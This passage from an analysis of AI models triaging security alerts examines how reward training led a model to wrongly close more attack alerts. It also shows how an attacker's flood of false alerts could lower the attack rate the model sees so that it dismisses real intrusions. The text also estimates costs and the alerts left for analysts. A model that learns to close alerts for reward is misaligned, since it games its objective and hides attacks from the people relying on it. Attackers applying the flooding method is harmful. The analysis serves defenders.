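If the probability of an attack is *p*, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, for closing the alert and 0.5*p* for sending it for review. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. Before this training, a small model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. After it, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not test this directly.

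A flood of false alerts could push *p* below the limit. Suppose six of every ten past alerts of one type were real, so the model earns more by sending them for review. The attacker adds 20 false alerts of that type for every ten ordinary ones, and analysts correctly label them as harmless. Only six in 30 are then real, so *p* is 0.2. Closing every alert of this type now earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.1 for review. As in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, correct labels would not protect the model. It could still do well if other details separated the real alerts from the false ones, so the attacker would need to make the two look alike.

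### What a flood costs and what is left for people

Canale's models cost between $0.0008 and $0.009 per alert, while the design with several agents by Tsegai and colleagues cost about $0.109. The table shows what these figures imply for a flood of 10,000 alerts, with Layman and Roden's slower group as a comparison:

| Reviewer | Time per alert | Cost of 10,000 alerts | Time if reviewed one at a time |
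|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, fastest and cheapest | 0.9 seconds | $8 | 2.5 hours |
| Canale, slowest and most expensive | 6.1 seconds | $90 | 17 hours |
| Tsegai and colleagues, several agents | 12.7 seconds | $1,090 | 35 hours |
| A person in the experiment | 21.4 seconds | – | 59 hours |

A company can run many copies of a model at once, and with 100 copies even the slowest design could finish in about 20 minutes. The company could therefore afford to review a single short flood, but not a continuous one unless it groups or throttles the alerts first. At Stick's reported rate of 250 false alarms a second, a full day would produce 21.6 million alerts. Reviewing them all would cost about $17,000 with Canale's cheapest model and $2.4 million with the design by Tsegai and colleagues.

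The number of alerts left for people depends mainly on how well the model recognises chaff. In the Snort example, there were 90 true alerts, about 1,000 ordinary false ones and 10,000 added by the attacker, and analysts could review 1,200. Suppose the model closes 90% of the ordinary false alerts and the same share of true alerts as in Canale's first test. The ranges cover both Gemini models:

| Situation | Alerts left for people | True alerts read |
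|---|---|---|
| No flood, no model | 1,090 | 90 |
| No flood, with a model | about 150 | 43–58 |
| Flood, no model | 11,090 | about 10 |
| Flood, model closes 90% of the chaff | about 1,150 | 43–58 |
| Flood, model closes half of the chaff | about 5,150 | 10–13 |
| Flood, model closes none of the chaff | about 10,150 | 5–7 |

On a normal day, this company would find more intrusions without the model, because its analysts can already read every alert. During a flood, the model could help a lot, but only if it recognised most of the chaff. The 90% figure comes from ordinary false positives, and nobody has shown that it applies to alerts designed to look like attacks. A model given a list of the software on each machine might easily dismiss many of Stick's packets, but it would have more trouble with chaff aimed at machines that are vulnerable.

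The company could use the model only when the queue exceeds review capacity. This would avoid the model's mistakes on quiet days, but an attacker could switch the model on by starting a flood. Even a model that closed 90% of the chaff would leave this company little spare capacity. Stick would need only another 40 seconds to send 20,000 alerts instead of 10,000. More than 2,100 alerts would then remain for the analysts, who would read only 24 to 32 of the 90 true ones.
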